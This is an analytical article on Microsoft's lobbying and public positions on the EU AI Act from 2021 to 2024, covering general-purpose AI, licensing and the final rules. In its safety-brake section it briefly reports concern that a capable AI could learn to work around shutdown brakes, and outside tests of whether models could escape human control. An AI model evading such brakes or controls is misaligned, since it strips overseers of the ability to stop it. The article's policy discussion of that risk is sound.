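# Microsoft's public positions on the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

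## 2021 to spring 2023: the draft AI Act and Microsoft's first positions

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Microsoft, which sells AI software and is a large investor in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has commented on the law from the first consultation to the recent debate over amending it. Its central statement is "Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally", a blog post containing a five-point proposal, which Brad Smith, the company's president, published on 29 June 2023. Microsoft's early position was simpler than its later one. The company wanted Europe to regulate risky uses of AI and to place most of the duties on the organisations that put AI to those uses.

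### Two company blogs

Microsoft publishes these views on two blogs. Microsoft On the Issues is the company-wide blog for "legal, public policy and citizenship topics". Senior staff write for it under their own names and titles; in spring 2023 they included the chief sustainability officer and a lawyer in charge of cybersecurity policy. The EU Policy Blog is its Brussels counterpart and comes from the company's European Government Affairs team, which handles its lobbying there. *About this Blog* describes the team's task as strengthening relations with the EU institutions and with governments across Europe. Many posts on the Brussels blog carry only a corporate byline. Between late May and the end of July 2021, Microsoft published seven such posts on AI, one of them featuring Margrethe Vestager, one of the two commissioners who had presented the draft law. Microsoft publishes more important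 statements under an executive's name, and it also ran Smith's June 2023 post on the Brussels blog.

Smith explained the reasons for such a blog when he launched Microsoft On the Issues as the company's general counsel. He wrote that software's spread into every part of life had drawn Microsoft into public debates on privacy, competition law, immigration and other matters. He wanted a "more direct line of communication" for the company's views, and he promised posts on the policies that would best help the next wave of computing succeed. Smith made little effort to hide that this was advocacy. A blog lets a company address officials, customers and journalists without going through an editor. Unlike a private meeting, it also leaves a dated public record, so outsiders can compare what the company tells the public with what it tells officials.

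### The law as the Commission proposed it

The Commission had raised the idea of an AI law in a White Paper of February 2020. Microsoft's *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe* (2020) commended the Commission for proposing a regulatory framework. Microsoft has never since opposed having a law, though it has disputed what the law should contain.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), which followed on 21 April 2021, sorted specific uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Commission wanted to ban uses in the first group, such as social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour. High-risk systems included those used for hiring, and others in education, critical infrastructure, the courts, policing and migration. Chatbots and deepfakes were limited-risk, and the main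 duty was to tell people that they were dealing with AI. Spam filters and video games were minimal-risk and faced almost no obligations. Schyns (2023), in *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, cites an estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of all AI would count as high-risk.

Most of the law's obligations apply to that high-risk group. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* lists requirements for data quality, documentation and traceability, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A system must also go through a conformity assessment, a check against these requirements, before anyone may sell it in the EU. The Commission took this design from European product-safety law, which covers machinery, toys and medical devices.

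The draft gave most of the duties to the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market. The "user", which the final Act calls the deployer, uses the system in its own work and has lighter duties. If an employer buys software for sorting CVs, the firm that wrote the software is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

A Commission proposal becomes law only if both the elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of member state governments, agree to it. Each settles its own position, and their negotiators then work out a common text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, the campaign group's own summary of Schyns's report, calls these talks secretive and says they tend to favour well-connected and well-funded lobbyists. Inside the Council, the member state holding the six-month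 rotating presidency drafts the compromise texts, so companies with a view on the AI Act wrote to the Czech presidency in the second half of 2022.

### A model with no single purpose

Product-safety law relies on makers knowing what their products are for. The maker of a CV-sorting program knows this, but the maker of a large language model cannot tell whether a customer will use it to draft birthday greetings or rank job applicants, because the customer decides that after the sale. Because a product's purpose determines its risk tier, a model without a set purpose has no tier. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022) reports that participants at an event held by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, raised this mismatch in late 2022.

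The Commission at first thought the law needed no definition of general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to minutes of Council meetings that Schyns obtained. On that reasoning, the duties would arise once somebody turned a model into a high-risk product, such as a hiring tool, but it was unclear who would then show that the underlying model was sound.

### "A Balancing Act", September 2021

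In *A Balancing Act*, a September 2021 post on the EU Policy Blog, Microsoft supported the draft AI Act's "vision and direction" but warned that too prescriptive a law might stifle the European AI industry it was meant to encourage. The company then asked for three changes.

Microsoft's first proposal was to add a new role of "deployer", responsible for how an organisation puts a system into practice. To show why this was needed, it described a restaurant that uses a text-analysis service to look for praise in customer reviews, which is harmless, and then uses the same service to scan CVs for key words, which may affect applicants' fundamental rights. Microsoft wanted accountability to lie with "those closest to the potentially impacted citizens", and added that suppliers often cannot see how customers build a service into their own systems. It still wanted suppliers to test their systems,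 provide transparency and have governance procedures, and it wanted the term "technology suppliers" moved from the draft's preamble into the binding part of the law.

The second request was for requirements that set an outcome or a process but leave the method open, since detailed rules might work for some systems and fail for others. The third was that whoever is closest to a system's use should also monitor it after sale. The first and third changes would have moved work from companies like Microsoft to their customers.

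The restaurant example supports both sides of the argument. The owner knows that the service is now reading CVs, but seems very unlikely to find out whether it ranks women's CVs lower than men's, or to correct it if it does.

Microsoft also made its case in private, partly with different arguments. Five days after the Commission published its draft, the company asked for a meeting about "the right balance on the regulatory front" and Europe's position relative to China, "where AI is less regulated", according to an email that Schyns obtained. In July 2021 its lobbyists discussed the possible effect on start-ups and small firms with Roberto Viola, of the Commission department overseeing the draft. The September post refers to balance but not to China or small firms.

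### The 2022 letter to the Czech presidency

General-purpose AI entered the Council's drafts in November 2021 and became a major point of dispute the following spring. Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* that the French presidency had proposed a definition covering systems for tasks such as image and speech recognition, including open-source ones. The presidency also wanted providers of these systems to carry out their own assessment, which would be less strict than the one for high-risk systems. Some governments welcomed this, while others wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act altogether.

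In autumn 2022 Microsoft sided with the second group. It wrote to the Czech presidency that there was "no need" for the law to treat general-purpose AI in a separate section. It added that without knowing a tool's purpose, "there is no way of being able to comply" with any of the high-risk requirements. Both quotations come from Schyns, writing for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. Schyns drew on documents obtained under freedom-of-information rules, public records and about a dozen interviews. The organisation is arguing a case, and two short quotations are weak evidence of what the whole letter said. They do fit what Microsoft had published a year earlier, though the tone had hardened. Microsoft had wanted suppliers written into the law in 2021, but it now opposed a section on the kind of system for which the supplier's role matters most.

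Others took similar positions. Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that several of the requirements would be difficult or impossible for them to meet. BSA (2022), a software trade association that Microsoft created in 1988 according to Schyns, published a joint industry statement in September urging the EU to reject the proposals. The US government sent the Czechs its own paper. The passage in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) describes suppliers as having "limited visibility" of later uses, which is close to Microsoft's 2021 wording. *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022), an industry letter from November, complained that the terms "provider" and "user" did not separate those who develop AI from those who deploy it.

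### Who should carry the duties?

One argument for Microsoft's view is that the deployer usually knows more than the model's maker about what determines risk, including who is affected, what decision follows from the output and whether a human checks it. The draft also treated risk management as a continuing process, and a company cannot keep reviewing the risks of a use it has never heard of. Imposing high-risk duties on a general model would also be disproportionate if, as BSA maintained, most of its uses are harmless. It would make every harmless use more expensive because of a few dangerous ones, and abandon the principle of regulating by risk on which the Commission had built the law.

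However, bias may enter a model through its training data, and a customer who rents access to the model over the internet can neither examine those data nor retrain it. Schyns argues that few small companies will build their own models, so exempting the companies that do "tears a massive hole in the regulation" and offers little to people who suffer discrimination. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who heads the European Digital SME Alliance, told her that large technology companies had asked members of his network to sign the BSA statement. The alliance advised them against it because it saw no benefit for small firms. DigitalEurope, another industry association, wanted the parties to be free to divide responsibilities by contract, but a customer such as a restaurant cannot negotiate terms with Microsoft.

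Under the high-risk requirements, it seems that neither the supplier nor the customer could be responsible for everything. An employer is clearly responsible for human oversight of its hiring decisions, while the supplier is responsible for the quality of the training data and for documenting how the model was developed, which it can do without knowing anything about its customers. Accuracy and robustness need work from both parties. Microsoft could better have argued that a supplier cannot comply with all of the requirements. Its claim that a supplier could comply with none of them was too strong, and is hard to reconcile with its own 2021 statement that suppliers should test their systems and be transparent about them.

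Several groups in the European Parliament wanted to draw a similar line. The liberal Renew group wanted the original makers of general-purpose systems to follow only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The centre-right European People's Party wanted to add the rules on risk management, data governance and transparency. The Greens and the Left went further and wanted any system with an indeterminate use to count as high-risk. The conservative ECR group, by contrast, wanted the law to exclude general-purpose systems by themselves.

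Microsoft was well placed to be heard in this debate. By mid-January 2023, members of the Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings with lobbyists on AI. Schyns counted 14 with Microsoft, behind only Google with 28 and the consumer organisation BEUC with 18. The true figures are surely higher, since most members and all assistants are exempt from reporting their meetings. One assistant told Schyns that Microsoft has an office a hundred metres from the Parliament and holds regular meetings, so it already has a connection when a bill like this one arrives.

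### The Council's position and ChatGPT

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. It gave general-purpose AI its own section, Title IA, and accepted that certain high-risk requirements would apply to such systems. They would apply through an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation, rather than directly. The Commission would set out the details in that act after a consultation and an impact assessment. Member states would "keep the final say" over the act, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022).

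Schyns called this kicking the can down the road by at least a year and a half, and counted it as a win for the large technology companies. That is partly right. Microsoft had asked for no section and got one with its contents left blank, and delay suited any company selling such systems in the meantime. But not all of the industry wanted it. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry's association, rejected the implementing act because it took the central question away from the legislators. The timing also makes it less likely that the autumn letters had much effect. The Czechs had already put the implementing act into the text in Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022), dated 23 September, four days before the BSA statement. Earlier lobbying may have mattered more, but Schyns concedes that the Council's secrecy makes the effect hard to trace.

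The member states' ambassadors agreed on the text of the Council's position on 18 November 2022 and sent it on for adoption without changes. The governments had therefore settled their approach to general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the product that made it famous, on 30 November. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) dates the Council's position to just after that launch, which is when the ministers voted on it.

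Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and service provider, and by February 2023 it had announced that it was building ChatGPT into all its Office products. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and its negotiators had set general-purpose AI aside for separate discussion. However, they were moving towards labelling "generative systems" high-risk if their text or images might pass for human work, which could include ChatGPT. Their rules for foundation models followed in June.

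## May and June 2023: Brad Smith's five-point proposal and its European version

In autumn 2022 Microsoft saw no need for the AI Act to treat general-purpose AI separately. By summer 2023 it wanted governments to license the most powerful models and the datacentres that run them.

Microsoft set out its new position in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023), a report that Smith launched in Washington on 25 May. Microsoft wrote it mainly for American readers. The White House had recently asked AI companies for safety commitments, and a week earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Congress that developers of the most capable models should need a licence. Microsoft endorsed that call and wanted a new US regulator to issue the licences. Three years later, *The problem with US AI policy* (Nusca, 2026) reported that Smith still thought US policy lacked clear rules.

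*Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (Smith, 2023) adapted the report's five points for the EU. Smith published the post on 29 June, two weeks after the European Parliament had voted on its version of the AI Act, and made the same case that morning at a conference Microsoft hosted in Brussels (Microsoft, 2023). The trilogue had just begun, so negotiators could still act on his proposals.

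Foo (2023), in *Microsoft president goes to Europe to shape AI regulation debate*, described the speech for Reuters as a repeat of the Washington message and added that Big Tech's suggestions could soften the effect of new rules on its business. Much of the post repeats the May report, but Smith made a few changes for Europe, including an important one on licensing.

### Safety frameworks and public procurement

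Smith's first point was that governments should build on existing safety frameworks. In the US this meant the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology had finished in January 2023. Microsoft promised to follow it in all its AI services. It also suggested an executive order requiring companies that sold critical AI systems to the federal government to attest that they followed it too.

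For Europe, Smith treated the AI Act itself as the framework. He suggested that public bodies buying high-risk systems could require suppliers to prove, through third-party audits, that they comply with international standards. This is stricter than the American proposal, in which vendors attest to their own compliance, though it would apply only to companies that sell to governments. The idea suited Microsoft because a company with customers in many countries would rather pass one international audit than a different one in each market. It would also have given public buyers better evidence than a supplier's own assurances.

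### Safety brakes for critical infrastructure

The second point was that AI controlling an electricity grid, a water system or city traffic should have a "safety brake", a built-in means of slowing or stopping it. Microsoft compared this with the brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in New York in 1854 by cutting the cable of his own elevator.

A government would first define which systems need a brake. Microsoft suggested those that affect large networks, deal with physical inputs and outputs, run at least partly on their own and could do large-scale harm. A customer-service chatbot at a power company would not need one. Developers would build in the brake, and operators would test and monitor the system. The system could run only in a licensed datacentre, which would provide a second brake. Smith explained in *Governing AI*, the podcast recording of his Washington speech, that the datacentre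 could still slow the model or turn it off if the power company's own controls failed. Microsoft added that the licence-holder did not have to be a large cloud company like itself, since a utility could build its own datacentre and apply for a licence.

In the June post, as in his foreword to the May report, Smith wrote that the law should make "operators" build the brakes. The detailed proposal gave that job to developers. The difference matters to a water company, which can test a brake but probably cannot design one. The June wording seems to be loose drafting, because Smith assigned the work to developers again in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that September. He wrote in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) that deployers should have to prove they can operate the brakes.

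Microsoft itself raised the objection that a very capable AI system might learn to work around its brakes. It replied that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found that neither was capable enough to escape human control. That finding covered only two models in early 2023 and could not show that a brake would hold against later ones. Microsoft accepted that the industry would have to keep testing.

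### Duties for each layer of the technology stack

In Washington, Smith called the third point the most substantive part of the plan. He wanted legal duties to follow the way engineers build AI. Microsoft described a "technology stack" in which each layer depends on those beneath it, and proposed rules for three layers: applications, models and datacentre infrastructure. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat are applications, and GPT-4 is a model. The infrastructure includes the supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, that Microsoft built for OpenAI and that OpenAI used to develop GPT-4. Other companies can rent access to GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud and build their own applications on it.

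Microsoft thought existing law would often be enough for applications. A bank may not discriminate by race or gender when it grants mortgages, even if it uses AI to make the decision. Smith accepted that companies at this layer might also have new duties specific to AI.

Microsoft wanted new law for models, but only for the few at the frontier, which it called highly capable. Under the May plan, developers of these models would notify a regulator before a large training run and assess the model for dangerous capabilities. Experts inside and outside the company would test it before release, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Microsoft proposed to define these models at first by the computing power used to train them, which is easy to measure. It admitted that this measure is an imperfect guide to what a model can do and would become outdated quickly as training became more efficient,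 so it wanted to move to a test of capabilities "in short order". Datacentres that train or run such models would need their own licences, with conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and possibly export controls.

The European version, posted in June, is shorter and milder than the May proposal. In it, Smith asked for obligations on "a defined class of highly capable foundation models", "calibrated to model-level risk", and for further obligations on infrastructure operators. In May he had written that the model layer "will require new regulations and licensing". In June he shortened this to "new regulations" and dropped the proposed new government agency. He kept licensed datacentres for critical infrastructure and referred readers to the May report for details. But he moved model licensing into a proposal for a voluntary international code, and did not ask the EU to write it into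 the AI Act.

There may be an innocent reason for this. Trilogue negotiators work from positions Parliament and the Council have already taken, and neither had proposed licences for models. Whatever the reason, Microsoft could support strict control of models in Europe when no vote on it was imminent there.

Dividing duties by layer is sensible because it gives each company work it can do. This division also moved Microsoft away from its earlier focus on deployers. Smith now wanted duties to fall on those closest to decisions on "design, deployment, and use", including the model's maker.

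But some harms, such as bias in CV screening, begin in the model and appear only in the application. Microsoft's proposed licence conditions dealt mainly with safety and security and would not have applied to models below the frontier. An employer using such a model would have depended on whatever help its supplier chose to give.

Smith ran into the same difficulty over privacy. In *The atom bomb or the airliner?*, Kahn (2023) recounts asking him that week whether foundation models could comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, when developers train them on vast amounts of internet text. Smith compared the model to an engine and the application to a car, and said that many GDPR issues "probably involve the car as much as the engine". As Kahn noted, this left it unclear whether the model itself would comply. Personal data enter a model during training, before anyone has built an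 application, so duties on the application cannot keep them out.

### Know your cloud, customers and content

Within this scheme Microsoft proposed duties to know one's cloud, one's customers and one's content, which it called KY3C. The idea comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify their clients' identities, judge the risk they pose and watch for suspicious transactions.

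Under the duty to know the cloud, the developer of a powerful model would have to use a licensed datacentre. In sensitive cases, whichever company dealt directly with a customer, be it the model's developer, the application's seller or the datacentre's operator, would have to know who that customer was. The third duty was to label content so that the public could tell when AI had produced or altered a video or recording. In his Senate testimony, Smith placed this duty on deployers.

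Microsoft also suggested that datacentres report computing jobs large enough to be training runs for new models. The comparison with banking is weaker here because a bank rarely competes with its account holders, whereas a cloud company with its own AI products would be checking on some of its rivals and reporting them to the regulator. Microsoft left open who should collect and keep the customer data. In September Smith acknowledged that lawmakers would have to balance such checks against privacy and freedom of expression.

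In Europe, Smith presented KY3C as something Microsoft would help its customers do, and did not ask for legislation. He noted that the AI Act did not expressly require customer checks, but thought the approach would be "key to meeting both the spirit and obligations of the act". He did not say which obligations he meant. Three weeks earlier, Microsoft had announced an AI Assurance Program to help customers apply KY3C and deal with regulators. Microsoft therefore had a commercial reason to describe KY3C as part of complying with the law.

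### Transparency, research and partnerships

The fourth point covered openness about AI and researchers' access to it. Smith supported the draft Act's requirements that providers tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and make artificial content easy to identify. To help identify such content, Microsoft was working with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a standards body with more than 60 members, including Adobe and the BBC. The coalition's specification lets software attach signed information about a file's origin. Microsoft planned to add this information to output from Bing Image Creator and Microsoft Designer, and Smith hoped that standards under the Act would use such industry work. The method identifies only content from participating tools, so someone faking a video of a politician can avoid it by using another tool.

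Microsoft also promised an annual transparency report. It wanted public funding for academic computing because the cost threatened to exclude universities from AI research. Its May commitments would give outside researchers access to Microsoft's and OpenAI's models through a software interface. Researchers could study how a model responds but not examine its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Microsoft noted that many experts thought keeping weights secret was essential for security.

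The fifth point, on public-private partnerships, is the vaguest. Smith wanted governments, companies and non-profits to use AI together to protect democracy, teach skills and advance sustainability, but his proposal would not have required anyone to act. In May Microsoft had cited precedents such as the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies made after a terrorist livestreamed his attack on two New Zealand mosques in 2019. Smith left the precedents out of the European version.

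### A voluntary international code

Smith's main addition for Europe was a plan for an international code of conduct. He wanted it in place before the AI Act applied, which was still some years away. The EU and the US had announced work on a voluntary code at the end of May, and the G7 leaders had agreed in Hiroshima to advance their discussions on AI governance. Smith wanted the EU and the G7 countries to pursue the code with India and Indonesia.

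Under the code, developers would attest that their systems met internationally agreed standards, and countries would recognise one another's certificates, so a system certified as safe in one country could qualify as safe in the others. Smith's model was the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose common standards mean that an aircraft needs no refitting between Brussels and New York. He wanted safety brakes, licences for highly capable models and duties on infrastructure operators to be "key elements" of the code, which signatory states would then incorporate into their national systems. He also suggested that some high-risk systems might need new international regulators. Smith told Pitchers in *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind* that he fully expected a voluntary code to become mandatory, but that it was "good to get it right" first.

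The strictest measures in the post therefore had no legal force, at least at first. Mutual recognition would spare companies from repeating tests, which would help small firms most. But it works only if the countries are about equally strict. If a developer could attest to its own compliance in a country with light rules and then sell in Europe on that basis, the code would weaken the AI Act. Smith did not explain how the code and the Act would fit together.

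Kahn thought the aviation comparison was also a matter of presentation. Altman had compared AI with nuclear power, which makes people think of catastrophe, while most people see airliners as useful and safe.

### How the requests compared with the draft Act

Smith presented his five points as consistent with the AI Act. Many of them were, because the draft already contained them.

| Smith's request | Position in the draft Act, June 2023 |
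|---|---|
| Risk management, testing before release and later monitoring | Present, for high-risk systems |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and identifying artificial content | Present |
| A register of high-risk systems | Present, as an EU database |
| Safety brakes for critical infrastructure | Partly present |
| Duties on highly capable models | In dispute between Parliament and the Council |
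| Licences for models and datacentres | Absent |
| Customer checks | Absent |

Kahn listed safety brakes among the items missing from the Act, which is only partly right. The Commission's 2021 draft already classed AI safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply as high-risk. It also required that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it. Smith added the second brake in the datacentre and the licence.

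Smith also did not address some of the most contested parts of the bill. Parliament had just voted for an article on foundation models in general, which included a duty to publish a summary of copyrighted training material. He mentioned the vote but not the article or copyright. His phrase "a defined class" suggests that he wanted a narrower rule than Parliament's, but only a reader who knew the bill would notice the disagreement. He did not mention open-source models either, which licensing would probably affect most.

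### Does licensing favour large companies?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that a licensing system would leave the most advanced models to a handful of companies. They thought this would be bad for safety as well as competition. If thousands of applications depend on one model, a single security flaw can affect them all, and if every employer screens CVs with the same tool, an applicant may be rejected everywhere.

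They also doubted that governments could enforce licences, because malicious developers would ignore them and the cost of training was falling fast. They estimated that developers could train a model like Falcon, among the most capable open-source language models of the time, for less than $1 million, using 384 chips for two months. Policing datacentres would require increasingly intrusive surveillance and would at most "buy a few years of time".

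Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, made a similar case in *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), published by the think tank Brookings. The commission oversees more than three million radio licences, and in his experience they had come to protect their holders more than the public. He attributed the AI licensing proposal to both Smith and Altman and called licensing a vehicle for "incumbent enrichment". He wanted a regulator to set binding standards for everyone who offers AI instead. Brookings discloses that Microsoft is a donor.

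Microsoft's staffing supports the critics' argument. The company had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, and GeekWire, a technology news site, observed that few others could match those resources when dealing with a licensing programme.

When Kahn put the objection to him in June, Smith replied that drivers need licences too, and that millions of people have managed to get them. He added that governments, not companies, write the rules. In September he told GeekWire, in the interview *Microsoft president Brad Smith supports plan for AI safety brakes*, that a system open in effect to only a few companies "would be a huge step backwards".

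The driving licence is a poor comparison. A driving test costs little, while Microsoft's plan called for outside testing, risk assessments, continued monitoring and deployment in licensed datacentres. Once an open-source developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it cannot choose the datacentre or monitor how the model is used, so it could not meet these conditions. Smith told the Senate that the effect on open-source models needed deep consideration, but he offered no solution.

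Microsoft's own report contained a better reply, that licensing would cover very few models. The supercomputer in Iowa had more than 10,000 advanced chips, compared with Falcon's 384, so a threshold near GPT-4 would probably not have required Falcon's developers to get a licence. A company that can afford to train at the larger scale can presumably also afford a licence.

This reply holds only while the threshold stays close to the frontier. As training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller developers every year, while one that rises with the frontier exempts models that the regulator considered dangerous a few years earlier. Carpenter (2024) examined licensing modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines and found that a simple version would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define. Smith asked the EU to regulate "a defined class"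 of models but did not propose its boundaries.

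## June 2023 to 2024: the negotiations over foundation models and the law that resulted

Negotiators spent much of the second half of 2023 arguing about which models the EU should regulate, a question Smith had left open. Parliament wanted duties on every foundation model, the Council had postponed the question, and by November three large member states wanted codes of conduct instead of legal duties. The December 2023 compromise imposed light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most capable.

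### What Parliament and the Council proposed

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its official summary of the vote. The amendments, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, included a new Article 28b on foundation models. The article applied whether the developer sold the model, rented out access to it, built it into a product or gave it away under an open-source licence.

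Before release, the developer would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would have to check its training data for bias, test the model's safety and cybersecurity, limit the model's energy use, register it in an EU database and write documentation that let other firms build on it lawfully. Developers of generative models would also have to put safeguards in place against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

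Parliament also tried to help the firms that buy models. The developer of a foundation model would have owed documentation, technical access and other assistance to any company that built the model directly into a high-risk system. Under Article 28a, unfair contract terms that a supplier imposed on a small firm or start-up would not have been binding, including terms that excluded the supplier's liability for gross negligence. This would have given some protection to customers too small to negotiate with a company like Microsoft.

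The Council set out its rules in its Article 4b and left the details for the Commission to settle later. According to a Council note of November 2023, the two institutions had similar concerns but targeted different parts of the supply chain. The Council's approach was lighter in the short run but could have become heavier once the Commission adapted the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems.

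### What Microsoft asked for

Microsoft's German subsidiary summarised its aims for the trilogue in the Bundestag lobby register, under *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024). It wanted a risk-based approach, and responsibilities divided along the technology stack and between system providers, users and foundation-model providers. It also wanted sensible requirements for foundation-model providers, workable rules on watermarking (marking content so software can recognise it as AI-made) and clear definitions of the law's scope.

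Microsoft filed this entry on 26 June 2024, thirteen days after the EU signed the Act, so it already knew the outcome. The entry uses the German word for "sensible" three times, but almost any lobbyist would describe their requests that way. It does show that Microsoft described its aim as getting suitable requirements for foundation models, not keeping them out of the law.

The position papers that Microsoft sent to member states were more specific. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers from the Swedish government under freedom-of-information rules and quoted parts of them in its November 2023 report. In September, Microsoft welcomed Parliament's "more targeted approach" and objected that the Council's would class many low-risk general-purpose systems as high-risk. It then asked governments to narrow Parliament's version in several ways:

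- remove the references to independent experts;
- exempt models that a company does not place on the market;
- drop the summary of copyrighted training data, which it called "disproportionate and burdensome";
- limit the transparency rules to images, audio and video;
- refer to energy efficiency instead of environmental impact.

Parliament would have let providers treat their systems as not high-risk if they notified the authorities. Microsoft wanted providers to keep their reasoning on file and show it only on request.

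Two of these requests are hard to reconcile with what Microsoft had published. Its May report had proposed that outside experts test highly capable models before release. In a June post, Smith had said he fully supported making artificial content easy to identify "whenever" an AI system produced it, and he gave no indication that the company wanted text left out. Microsoft's position is partly defensible because the May proposal covered only a few frontier models, while Article 28b covered all foundation models, and because a mark in text is easier to remove than one in a video. But Article 28b mentioned independent experts only as an example of a suitable method, so Microsoft was objecting to a fairly weak provision.

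The documents also help date Microsoft's change of position on regulating models. Minutes of a meeting with the Commission in March 2023 show the company still asking for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the Parliament, told Corporate Europe Observatory that Microsoft's ethics staff had pressed her that month for voluntary commitments. In Washington at the end of May, Smith called for licensing.

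In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft wrote that the Act should focus "only on the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". Four days later, it became public that the negotiators were considering separate tiers of models. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Microsoft had inside knowledge and had changed its position to exploit it. Microsoft may well have known about the talks, but it is doubtful that it changed its position, because Smith had publicly asked for rules on a class of highly capable models in June. Microsoft took a similar position outside the EU in its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, dated 26 October, which supported a coordinated global licensing regime for frontier models, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023).

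Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to mid-October, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had by far the most. In March, the busiest month, Microsoft had four. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them with industry. These figures measure access but not whether the meetings changed anyone's mind.

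### Google, OpenAI and the European start-ups

Microsoft and Google disagreed on the main question of whether to regulate models themselves. Microsoft accepted duties on the most capable models whatever their use. In an October paper to negotiators, Google (2023) wanted rules on general-purpose AI to cover only systems used in high-risk applications, with a code of practice drawn up separately. The large American companies, which Corporate Europe Observatory treats as a bloc, did agree on some other points. For instance, Google and Meta, like Microsoft, opposed the copyright summary.

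Shortly before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI had made the same argument about applications that Microsoft made in March. In 2023 Altman said the company would leave the EU if it could not comply with the law, but later withdrew the threat. Smith, by contrast, told Euronews (2023) in June that he was "encouraged" by the legislation. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

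The European start-ups had different interests. Mistral AI, a French company founded in May 2023, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, hoped to build models that could compete with American ones. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and founding adviser to Mistral, helped to start an open letter from 150 European companies against heavy regulation of foundation models. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* describes how both start-ups put pressure on their national governments. Bram Vranken, who wrote it, works for Corporate Europe Observatory, so the article does not independently support that organisation's account. Still, a young French company had obvious reasons of its own to lobby the French government, so there is no need to suppose that Microsoft was behind it.

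### Three governments and a compromise

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models in a joint paper (Reuters, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, Inquirer, 2023). The codes would carry no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv (2023), and would apply to small developers as well as large ones. According to The Decoder, the three governments feared that a code binding only the big, mostly American companies would make customers trust smaller European ones less.

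The three governments' plan differed in both respects from the position Microsoft had stated, which asked for legal duties on the most capable models and none on the rest. Corporate Europe Observatory cites no document in which Microsoft asked for that plan, though weaker rules would certainly have cost the company less.

Some of the industry did back the governments. DigitalEurope (2023) supported limiting the rules on foundation models to transparency, and warned that a firm with 50 employees might pay well over €300,000 to put one AI product on the market. That estimate is for selling a product, so it is weak evidence against duties on model developers.

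Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue. Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, said that leaving foundation models to later implementing acts might end the deadlock but "is not the desired scenario" (Mangin, *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*).

Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a compromise on 28 November. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and created two tiers. All models would need evaluation, documentation and a copyright policy. The higher tier, for systemic risk, would cover any model that was trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations or that at least 10,000 business users in the EU had access to. France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish approach a few days before the last trilogue, according to Agence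 Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*.

The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, as European Sources Online records. The final Act kept the two tiers but lowered the computing threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵ operations. This mattered to Microsoft because outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, above the final threshold but below the one in the Spanish draft. The number of business users became one of the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model.

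### The final rules on general-purpose models

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider must:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
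- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

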